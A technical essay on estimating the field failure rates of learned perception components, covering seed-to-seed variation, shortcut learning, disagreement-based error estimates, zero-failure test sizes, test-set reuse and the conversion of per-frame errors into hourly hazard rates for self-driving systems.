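|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies differed more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. The standard score barely predicted which copies would do well. For every corruption, the 95% interval for the correlation between the score on corrupted images and the standard score included zero. On ObjectNet, the correlation with the standard score was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

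Still, the average fall in accuracy is much larger than the spread. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points whatever the seed, so most of that loss comes from the change in the images. Underspecification adds a few points of uncertainty, which an engineer cannot remove by choosing the copy with the best ordinary test score.

The medical examples involve fewer copies and weaker statistics. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on 287 cases from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 standard test cases (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type.

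Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. For one type, with 798 cases, variation this large was unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). Chance could explain the variation in the other three types tested. With four tests, chance alone would produce at least one result this extreme about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

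Researchers trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using three types of network with five random seeds each. The data came from a collection of 703,782 patients. On held-out data, the models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that summarizes precision and recall. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models performed worse and differed more from one another. When two models differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or at different times. An average score would not show this, because two models can fail equally often on different patients.

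Later measurements confirm that networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in other ways, though they do not measure field failures either. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits. The standard deviation of accuracy between networks was 0.057 percentage points. They then used a verification program to try to prove, for 100 images per network, that no pixel change up to a given size would alter the output. At one size, the proofs succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the share of images with successful proofs.

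Some of this contrast comes from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a fixed test accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so a missing proof does not mean that a harmful pixel change exists.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives a reason to worry less about random seeds. Jordan proves that if a group of retrained networks is calibrated, meaning that when 80% of them choose a label, the label is right 80% of the time, then their error rates must differ by a predictable amount on any finite test set. Their true error rates over the whole distribution hardly differ. Seeds that do well on one test set therefore do no better on average on another, so an engineer gains little by picking the seed with the best test score. The language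 model BERT-Large was an exception, and its runs had real differences. The proof also requires the networks to be calibrated on the inputs in question, and networks often lose calibration when the inputs change.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds a term for variation between training seeds to the uncertainty in comparing two medical-imaging models. If each model's score has a standard deviation of one percentage point between seeds, the standard error of the difference cannot fall below √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points, however large the test set. In the paper's simulations, a difference had to exceed three points before it was safe to claim that one method was better. But the one-point figure comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the variation may be the test-set noise that Jordan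 describes. Sanchez and colleagues expect the figure to be smaller on large test sets, except perhaps within subgroups.

The seed term applies to a training procedure or to a comparison between two procedures. Once engineers have frozen and tested one network, the test results are evidence about that network, and the fact that other seeds could have produced different networks does not make its measured failure rate less certain.

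### When the data reward the wrong rule

In underspecification, a good rule and a bad one fit the data equally well. In other cases, the bad rule fits better. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues use the term "shortcut learning" for a wide range of problems in which a network scores well by following a rule other than the intended one (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020).

In 2019, Winkler and others described a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink marks, a case that D'Amour and colleagues also discuss. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions that they judged to be cancerous. The marks may carry information that the picture of the lesion lacks, because the doctor had examined the patient. A network that ignored them would have scored worse on held-out images from the same clinics. In use, however, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis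 before the doctor has marked anything. Retraining with different random seeds would probably not reveal the problem, since every well-trained copy would learn to use the ink.

An important objection to the argument from many functions is that training does not pick at random among the 2^1,038,576 candidates. The networks that could memorize random labels still classified most new images correctly after training on true labels, so training must tend to produce functions that generalize. Engineers can also influence this tendency. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links the learning rate to how much a network relies on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label only in the training data.

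But a consistent preference helps only if it favors the right rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) examines models that can use both a feature that determines the label and another that only tends to occur with it. When the second feature was easier to learn, the models relied on it more and had a lower loss on ordinary test data. This reliance raised the loss when the two features varied independently, as they might in use. If red is easier to learn than an octagonal outline, a preference for easy rules will consistently produce the worse of the two stop-sign detectors.

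Even when a training method has a fixed rule for choosing among solutions that fit the data, the model's behavior can still depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simple network whose training always returns the solution with the smallest weights in its final layer. Two such networks with different random first layers had the same error on ordinary data. A small shift in the inputs, designed to harm one of them, tripled its error and barely affected the other. Because the researchers chose the shift for this purpose, the result shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often it occurs.

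Newer models use shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process images and text, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on examples where familiar associations mislead. With more varied examples, the models became more accurate on misleading associations absent from fine-tuning, but less accurate on ordinary images. Part of their original accuracy on ordinary images may therefore have come from shortcuts.

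### Predicting accuracy elsewhere from the test score

In practice, models that do better on the test set usually do better on other data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on original and changed distributions, including variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across architectures, training-set sizes and training durations. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images from hospitals.

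The results of D'Amour and colleagues fit this pattern. BiT beats ResNet-50 on the standard test and on all five stress tests in the table. The correlation between standard and stress-test scores nearly disappears among copies of one network, whose standard scores differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. So the standard test score helps in choosing between very different models, but not between models that score nearly the same, which is often the choice left at the end of development.

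*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which models that scored better on the original distribution did worse on the changed one. On such datasets, researchers who select models by their original score will miss the ones that do best on the changed distribution.

To get a failure rate from the correlation, an engineer also needs the line's slope and intercept. Estimating them takes labeled field data for several models, and the engineer could use such data to test the detector directly. If other teams had already measured the line for the same change of conditions, using it could still save effort, but the new detector might not fall on it.

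### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Retraining can also help estimate the error rate without labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. If both networks have an error rate of ε, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2ε. The measured disagreement rate was close to the error rate, which was typically 1 to 1.3 times as high on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers.

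Calibration explains why the rate at which two retrained networks disagree matches their error rate. Let *p_k* be the share of retrained networks that give an input the label *k*. Two randomly chosen networks agree on that input with probability Σ *p_k*², so they disagree with probability 1 − Σ *p_k*². If the group is calibrated, then among inputs with the same shares, label *k* is correct with frequency *p_k*. A randomly chosen network is then right on those inputs with probability Σ *p_k*², so its error rate equals the disagreement rate. For example, when the networks split 90 to 10, both rates are 18%.

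The method fails when the networks share a mistake. If every copy of the stop-sign detector learned the color rule, they would all miss the faded signs, so their disagreement would be zero and their error on those signs 100%. The figures from D'Amour and colleagues show a milder version of this.

| Networks and images | Disagreement between two copies | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 16.0% | 24.1% |
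| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 74.1% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 25.3% | 48.0% |

For BiT, the disagreement is only about half the error, perhaps because all copies started from the same pretrained network. Pretraining does not always have this effect. When Jiang and colleagues compared photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, disagreement was often closer to error for pretrained networks than for others. But for pretrained networks the two did not match on three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

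Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. In the theory, error and disagreement differ by at most the calibration error, but measuring calibration error on new data requires labels, which would give the error rate directly. Assuming that calibration carries over from old data is unsafe, because in their tests with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and worse again on images from another source. Jiang's team added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper.

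Disagreement can still help rank models without calibration. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found calibration badly off on two changed datasets, but the ranking of models by agreement correlated with their ranking by accuracy at 0.926 and 0.979. Even a correct ranking does not give the error rate, because every model's error rate could be twice the estimate without changing the order.

Attempts to use disagreement to set an upper limit on the error have had mixed results. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) compares three such limits. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on pixelated images, the true error was 32.0%. One earlier method set the limit too low, at 28.1%, another gave 47.9%, and the paper's own method gave 76.9%. On a newer set of CIFAR-10 images that the researchers had partly altered to mislead the network, the error was 35.7%, and all three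 limits were too low, at 15.4%, 20.2% and 28.5%.

For a detector in a car, disagreement between copies is most useful as a warning of errors. If two copies disagree on 2% of unlabeled road images, at least one of them is wrong on each of those images, so their average error is at least 1%. Low disagreement does not show that the error is low, because the copies can make the same mistakes. If all copies make the same mistake on one sign in 5,000, that mistake alone produces twice the failure rate allowed by a target pfd of 10⁻⁴, but it adds nothing to the disagreement.

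### What properties of the data can support

An audit of the dataset can check several assumptions behind an estimate of the field failure rate without running the network. Auditors can relabel a sample of images, look for test images that also occur in training, and compare the share of images showing snow or dusk with fleet records. If the test set contains no snowy signs, it cannot support a claim about winter driving, though the detector may still work well in snow.

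The choice of data can also make a model more likely to learn a good rule. D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time stamps, one of the suspect signals, and it performed just as well on held-out data. Adding faded signs to the training images might likewise steer the detector away from the color rule. Engineers find out whether it has by testing the trained network on faded signs that it has not seen.

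If the engineers train several copies of the detector and keep the one that does best on such a stress test, its score is partly luck, as with any test set used for selection. Le and Cao split their 100 images per network into two halves and counted each network's proofs on each half. The correlation between the two counts was at least 0.97 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images. The engineers therefore need faded signs that they didn't use for selection to estimate how often the chosen detector misses such signs.

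## How many test cases a low failure rate requires

To estimate how often the chosen detector misses faded signs, or signs in general, engineers run it on fresh cases and count the failures. The number of cases they need depends on the failure rate they want to claim and how confident they want to be. The calculations below assume that they draw cases independently from the operational profile, that the labels are correct and that the detector does not change.

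### A test without failures

If the pfd is *x*, one case passes with probability 1 − *x*, and *n* independent cases all pass with probability (1 − *x*)^*n*. Suppose all *n* do pass. A high *x* could still have produced this result, but only by luck. The engineers choose how much luck to allow for, say α = 5% or 1%, and rule out every *x* that would have produced a perfect result less often than that. The largest remaining *x* is the upper confidence bound. It satisfies

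(1 − *x*)^*n* = α, so *n* = ln α / ln(1 − *x*).

For small *x*, ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. At 95% confidence, *n* failure-free cases therefore support a pfd of at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

| Claimed pfd | Failure-free cases, 95% | Failure-free cases, 99% | Nonstop driving for the 99% test, one car, five signs an hour |
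|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 38 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1.05 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 105 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion | about 105,000 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more test cases, while demonstrating a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many.

Engineers have used this calculation for a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a software-based shutdown system that had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. The operator volunteered to demonstrate 5,000 failure-free responses to simulated demands, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence in that figure. The regulator based the license on qualitative arguments and treated the test as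 separate evidence.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a similar table from an IEC 61508 annex on existing software. For SIL 2, the table requires 4.6 × 10³ failure-free demands at 99% confidence. That number supports a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, the strict end of the SIL 2 band, whereas 459 would be enough for the lenient end. For SIL 1 in continuous use, the reproduced table gives 4.6 × 10⁵ hours at 99% confidence but 3 × 10⁶ hours at 95%. The first figure is probably a misprint for 4.6 × 10⁶, since higher confidence cannot require less testing.

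### Observed failures and rates per hour

Most tests of a learned component do produce failures. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to *k* failures in *n* cases. It rules out every *x* that would have produced *k* or fewer failures with a probability below α, so the upper bound solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *x*^*j* · (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *j*) = α, summed over *j* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. With *k* = 0 this is the zero-failure formula again. The 95% bound of 0.41% for 30 failures in 10,000 images, used earlier for the stop-sign detector, comes from this equation.

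If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the number of failures in *T* hours has a Poisson distribution with mean λ*T*. The chance of no failures is e^(−λ*T*), and setting this equal to α gives the required failure-free test time, *T* = ln(1/α)/λ. If *k* failures occur, the bound on λ is the value that satisfies Σ e^(−λ*T*) · (λ*T*)^*j* / *j*! = α, again summed over *j* = 0 to *k*.

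When failures are rare, the per-demand and per-hour bounds have almost the same form. Each is a number from this table divided by the number of cases or hours.

| Failures observed | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 10.05 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 13.11 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 20.14 |

A fleet needs about 460,500 failure-free hours to show at 99% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1. A hundred cars driving around the clock would take 192 days to accumulate those hours.

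The Poisson formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is a substantial assumption. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it accumulates 35,040 failure-free hours by the end of 28 February 2020. The formula would then give an upper bound on its failure rate of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence, and the program would fail the next day. The arithmetic is correct, but those hours did not include a 29 February, when the program also has to work.

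### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs far more cases

The simplest generalization bounds use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a loose bound when failure rates are low. With no failures observed in *n* cases, its upper bound on the pfd is √(ln(1/α) / (2*n*)). To bring this down to 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, engineers would need about 230 million cases, compared with 46,050 by the exact formula. With 46,050 cases, the Hoeffding bound is 0.71%.

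The difference comes from the step in the proof that limits each factor to e^(*t*²/8). That limit holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, whatever its average, so it has to cover the most variable case, an outcome that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has a variance of 1/4. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴ has a variance of about 10⁻⁴, which is 2,500 times smaller. The count of rare failures therefore varies little, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take this into account.

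The required numbers of cases therefore grow differently:

- exact: *n* ≈ ln(1/α) / *x*
- Hoeffding: *n* = ln(1/α) / (2*x*²)

Their ratio is 1/(2*x*), which is 5 for a pfd of 10% and 5,000 for a pfd of 10⁻⁴. If the proof keeps the true probability *x* in that step instead of replacing it with the worst case, the zero-failure result becomes (1 − *x*)^*n* again and the difference disappears.

### The chance that a good component fails the test

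The confidence level limits only how often a bad component passes, and a zero-failure test also rejects many good ones. Suppose the target is a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, and the detector's true pfd is 10⁻⁴, ten times better than required. The probability that it gets through the required 4,603 cases without a failure is 0.9999^4,603, or 63%, so 37% of such detectors would fail the test. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a pfd of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, 44 times better than the target.

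Engineers can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows some failures. Each test in the table supports a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Passes if pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Passes if pfd is 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Passes if pfd is 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| 1 | 6,636 | 16% | 62% | 86% |
| 2 | 8,403 | 21% | 76% | 95% |
| 3 | 10,042 | 26% | 86% | 98% |
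| 5 | 13,105 | 36% | 95% | 99.8% |

A detector that is only twice as good as required will probably fail all of these tests. The zero-failure figure is the minimum number of cases needed to show that a component meets the target, and if developers plan for only that many, the component is likely to pass only if it is far better than the target.

Allowing failures may be unacceptable for other reasons. The reactor's regulator would not license a system with a known fault, however good its measured pfd. That policy is hard to apply to a camera detector, since engineers can nearly always find an image it gets wrong.

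### The limit for very low rates

The avionics requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They asked what testing could do to support a claim that a system meets the requirement.

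If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and an observer knows nothing else about it, one model of that ignorance gives a probability of *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀) that it survives another *t* hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. For a 50% chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours without failing. Stronger prior beliefs would shorten the test, but they would need their own evidence. Other statistical methods change the figure by less than a factor of ten, which is too little to help when the gap between the hours tested and the hours required is several orders of magnitude.

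*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches the same conclusion from the standard theory of life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system until a set number have failed. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

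One failure is also too little evidence for deciding whether to accept a system. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows this in an appendix. If a test ends at the first failure and wrongly rejects a good system 5% of the time, it accepts a system with ten times the failure rate more than half the time. Reducing that second risk to about 1% requires waiting for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies under test.

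Fixing faults as they appear improves a system more and more slowly, because the frequent faults show up first and the rarer ones take longer to find. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

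In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini say that their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on the pfd that can be claimed for software, although engineers often quote it as setting one at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. How low a claim can go depends on the system, the confidence required and how much testing its makers can do. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs had become more important. Targets had also become stricter, with a proposed British reactor's protection system needing a pfd of 10⁻⁹.

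They disagree with people who argue that systems should be certified without evidence of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate because such evidence is infeasible to obtain. They suggest instead openly accepting that confidence is limited, setting a less strict requirement, at least for the early years of service, or not deploying the system.

### Miles without a driver

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

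Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. With *k* observed deaths, the relative margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√*k*, so the estimate requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

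When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and more than 220 million through March 2026, according to Waymo (2026). The Waymo safety page gives 271.3 million through June 2026. At Waymo's reported rate of more than 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

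Driving 275 million miles completes the demonstration only if no deaths occur. Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together. It reports 55 fewer such crashes than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies that Waymo's vehicles had about three. If none of the three was fatal, the 95% upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes after 271.3 million miles is 1.10 per 100 million miles. The bound rises to 1.75 if one was fatal and to 2.9 if all three were.

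The evidence about serious crashes is much stronger. Three such crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, compared with Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. The gap is large enough to allow for considerable error in the benchmark, which Waymo itself derived from police records and adjusted for where its cars drive.

Waymo's mileage does not refute Kalra and Paddock's main claim that developers could not drive enough test miles before putting the cars on sale or into service. Waymo accumulated these miles in service. The total also combines different software releases, and Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier miles.

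### What spoils the count

**Reusing the test set.** Suppose engineers test 20 candidate detectors, each with a true pfd of 10⁻³, on the same 4,603 signs. Each detector has a 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 18% if they fail independently, and can be as high as 20% otherwise. If the engineers report only the result of a detector that passed and claim 99% confidence, they overstate their confidence.

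If the number of candidates is fixed, engineers can correct for this by dividing α among them. With 20 candidates and an overall α of 1%, each must pass 7,598 cases instead of 4,603. This still works if the engineers redesign the detector after each failed attempt, as long as they learn nothing from the test except that the candidate failed, because they then produce the same sequence of candidates as they would have without seeing the data.

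Once developers look at the images that the detector missed and adjust it to handle them, the correction no longer works, because the test images have become training images. A network that can memorize random labels can also memorize a few dozen missed signs, so a perfect score on the same set afterwards is little evidence of how well the detector will recognize other signs.

Littlewood and Wright point out that if testers keep repeating the 4,603-demand test, the system will eventually pass, whatever its true pfd. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ has an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts.

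A less obvious version is to extend the test after a failure. Engineers plan for 4,603 cases, see one failure, continue to 6,636, see another and continue to 8,403. Each number is correct for a test planned at that length from the start. But extending the test gives a component with a pfd of 10⁻³ three chances to pass, so its total chance of passing rises from 1% to 1.6% at the second stage and about 2% at the third. A valid plan either fixes the length in advance or divides α among the stages.

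Littlewood and Wright propose a Bayesian rule that still counts earlier failures after engineers repair the fault. Starting from a uniform prior, in which every probability of failure on demand is equally likely, the rule initially requires 4,602 failure-free demands. If the system fails on demand 1,000, it must then pass another 5,635. If it fails on the last demand, it must pass only 2,033 more.

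They consider this too lenient and prefer a requirement about future operation, such as a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. This also takes 4,602 failure-free demands at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. The second test is therefore longer than the first, even if the failure occurs on the last demand of the first test. The rule is stricter because it takes into account how high the pfd might be in the unlikely event that it exceeds 10⁻³, whereas a bound at 10⁻³ does not.

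Label errors can hide failures or create false ones. Suppose the detector is perfect but annotators have mislabeled one sign in 1,000. A test of 46,050 signs would then show about 46 apparent failures, far too many to support a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Engineers would inspect those cases and correct the labels.

That inspection removes false failures but doesn't find hidden ones, because nobody has a reason to recheck a sign that both the annotator and the detector missed. If the labels hide a fifth of all failures, a bound of 10⁻⁴ on recorded failures rises only to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for actual failures. If they hide nearly all of them, the bound is worthless. Checking a random sample of the apparent successes can help, but showing this way that hidden failures are rarer than 10⁻⁴ takes about as many careful checks as the original test had cases.

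**Retraining after the test.** A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm this can do. Littlewood and Wright's rule assumes that the repair leaves the pfd no worse, so it does not cover this case. The assumption is especially doubtful for a learned component. A programmer may change one line and show that the rest of the program is untouched, but retraining can change every parameter of a network, including those it used to handle other signs correctly. The safe course is to restart the test on the retrained detector with fresh cases.

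### Ways to need fewer cases

Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, define statistical testing as testing with cases that are as likely to come up in the test as in actual use. Importance sampling deliberately departs from this. Engineers choose difficult cases more often than they occur in use, and then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If input *i* has probability *Q(i)* in use and *G(i)* in the test, the estimate is

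*x̂* = (1/*n*) · Σ *f(i)* · *Q(i)*/*G(i)*, summed over the *n* test cases.

On average this equals the true pfd, provided that the test can select every input on which the component might fail.

Suppose 1% of the signs in a city are faded, and the detector misses 1% of the faded signs and no others. Its pfd is then 10⁻⁴. Engineers need about 96 failures to estimate this to within 20%, which would take about 960,000 signs drawn at random. If half of the test signs are faded, about 19,200 signs are enough, and each failure on a faded sign gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

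This reduction in test cases depends on knowing that faded signs make up 1% of encounters. If they make up 3%, the true pfd is three times the estimate. It also depends on knowing where the failures are, because importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed to measure a known weakness but can't rule out an unknown one. The test contains only about 9,600 ordinary signs, and even if the detector passes them all, the 95% bound on its pfd from ordinary signs is still 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, three times the estimated total. To show that failures on ordinary signs contribute less than 10⁻⁴, engineers would still need to test about 30,000 of them.

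Simulation reduces the time each test case takes. Butler and Finelli calculate the total testing time for their ten-hour mission with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, assuming a computer needs 0.1 seconds per test. A system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that receives an input per hour needs 31.7 years, and one that receives an input per day needs 1.3 years. They warn that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that someone must also decide whether each output is correct.

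A simulator that generates images can label the signs automatically because it places them itself. To rely on tests with these images, engineers must assume that the detector fails on them as often as on real ones, and that the simulator produces rare conditions with the right frequency. Checking the first assumption requires real images. If the detector handles 3 million simulated signs without a failure, the formula gives a pfd of at most 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that its pfd on real signs is at most 10⁻⁵, ten times that bound, would still take about 300,000 real signs without a failure.

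## From errors per frame to hazardous failures per hour

The counts above treat each encounter with a sign as one case. Most tests count errors on single images, but the safety target for a function in constant use limits dangerous failures per hour. Converting between the two takes more than multiplying by the number of images per hour, because a car's sensors see the same object many times in a row.

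A sensor that takes one measurement every 0.05 seconds produces 72,000 frames per hour. If every wrong frame were hazardous, a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per hour would allow an error probability of 10⁻⁷ / 72,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per frame. A detector that is wrong on 0.3% of frames makes 216 errors per hour, about two billion times the target.

Most of those errors do no harm. Missing a parked car on the far side of the street doesn't change how the vehicle should drive. Brief errors also matter little, because the tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a system whose tracker dropped a car only after nine missed frames in a row.

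### Runs of wrong frames

The hourly rate of long runs of errors is therefore more informative than the rate of wrong frames. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures*, show how to calculate it. Let λ₁ be the number of errors that begin per hour, and λ_j the hourly rate of runs with at least *j* wrong frames. A run reaches frame *j* only if it has reached frame *j* − 1 and the error continues, so

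λ_j = λ_(j−1) · P(frame *j* is wrong, given that the previous *j* − 1 frames of the run were wrong).

If an error always continues to the next frame with the same probability *r* (the persistence), this becomes λ_j = λ₁ · *r*^(*j*−1). Suppose one error begins per hour and ten consecutive wrong frames, or half a second, create a hazard. The hazard rate is 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002 per hour with *r* = 0.5 and rises to 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 per hour, about 200 times as high, with *r* = 0.9.

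The same calculation applies to the detector that is wrong on 0.3% of frames. An average run of wrong frames lasts 1/(1 − *r*) frames, so 216 · (1 − *r*) runs begin each hour.

| Persistence *r* | Errors that begin per hour | Runs of ten or more wrong frames per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (independent frames) | 215 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.5 | 108 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 8.4 |

A test set of unrelated images would give the same score of 0.3% in all three cases. To estimate *r*, engineers need labeled recordings of continuous driving, although consecutive frames carry less information than the same number of unrelated images.

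A single value of *r* can also underestimate how often long runs of errors occur. Suppose 99% of errors are flickers with *r* = 0.5, and 1% come from hard-to-detect objects, with *r* = 0.99. On average, an error continues into its second frame with probability 0.505. Using that average for every error would underestimate the rate of 20-frame runs by a factor of about 3,600, because nearly all long runs come from the hard-to-detect objects. The formula from Berk and colleagues avoids this problem by allowing a different probability at each step, but estimating those probabilities requires examples of long runs, which are rare.

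### A test plan in hours

Berk and colleagues attribute runs of errors to conditions that last a few seconds, such as low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects little light. When runs are rare and the test is long, the numbers of runs in separate periods are nearly independent. Engineers can then apply the Poisson formula to runs, though it would be wrong for frames.

The team prefers a Bayesian test plan because engineers often misread significance tests. Suppose 20% of the systems under test meet the target, and a test at the 5% level passes half of them, or 10% of the total. The test also passes up to 5% of the systems that miss the target, or 4% of the total. Up to 29% of the systems that pass would therefore miss the target, though many engineers would expect 5%. The share is near 29% only if the bad systems narrowly miss the target, since much worse ones would rarely pass.

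The Bayesian plan starts with a prior distribution for the error rate λ, proportional to λ^(*a*−1) · e^(−*b*λ). After *x* errors in *t* hours, the distribution has the same form, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *t* in place of *b*. The plan uses Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice when nothing is known in advance, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. To reach a 95% probability that λ is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a sensor must complete 1.92 × 10⁷ hours without a safety-relevant error. A hundred cars driving around the clock would need 22 years to accumulate those hours. If one error occurs in that time, the 95% limit rises to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the sensor misses the target.

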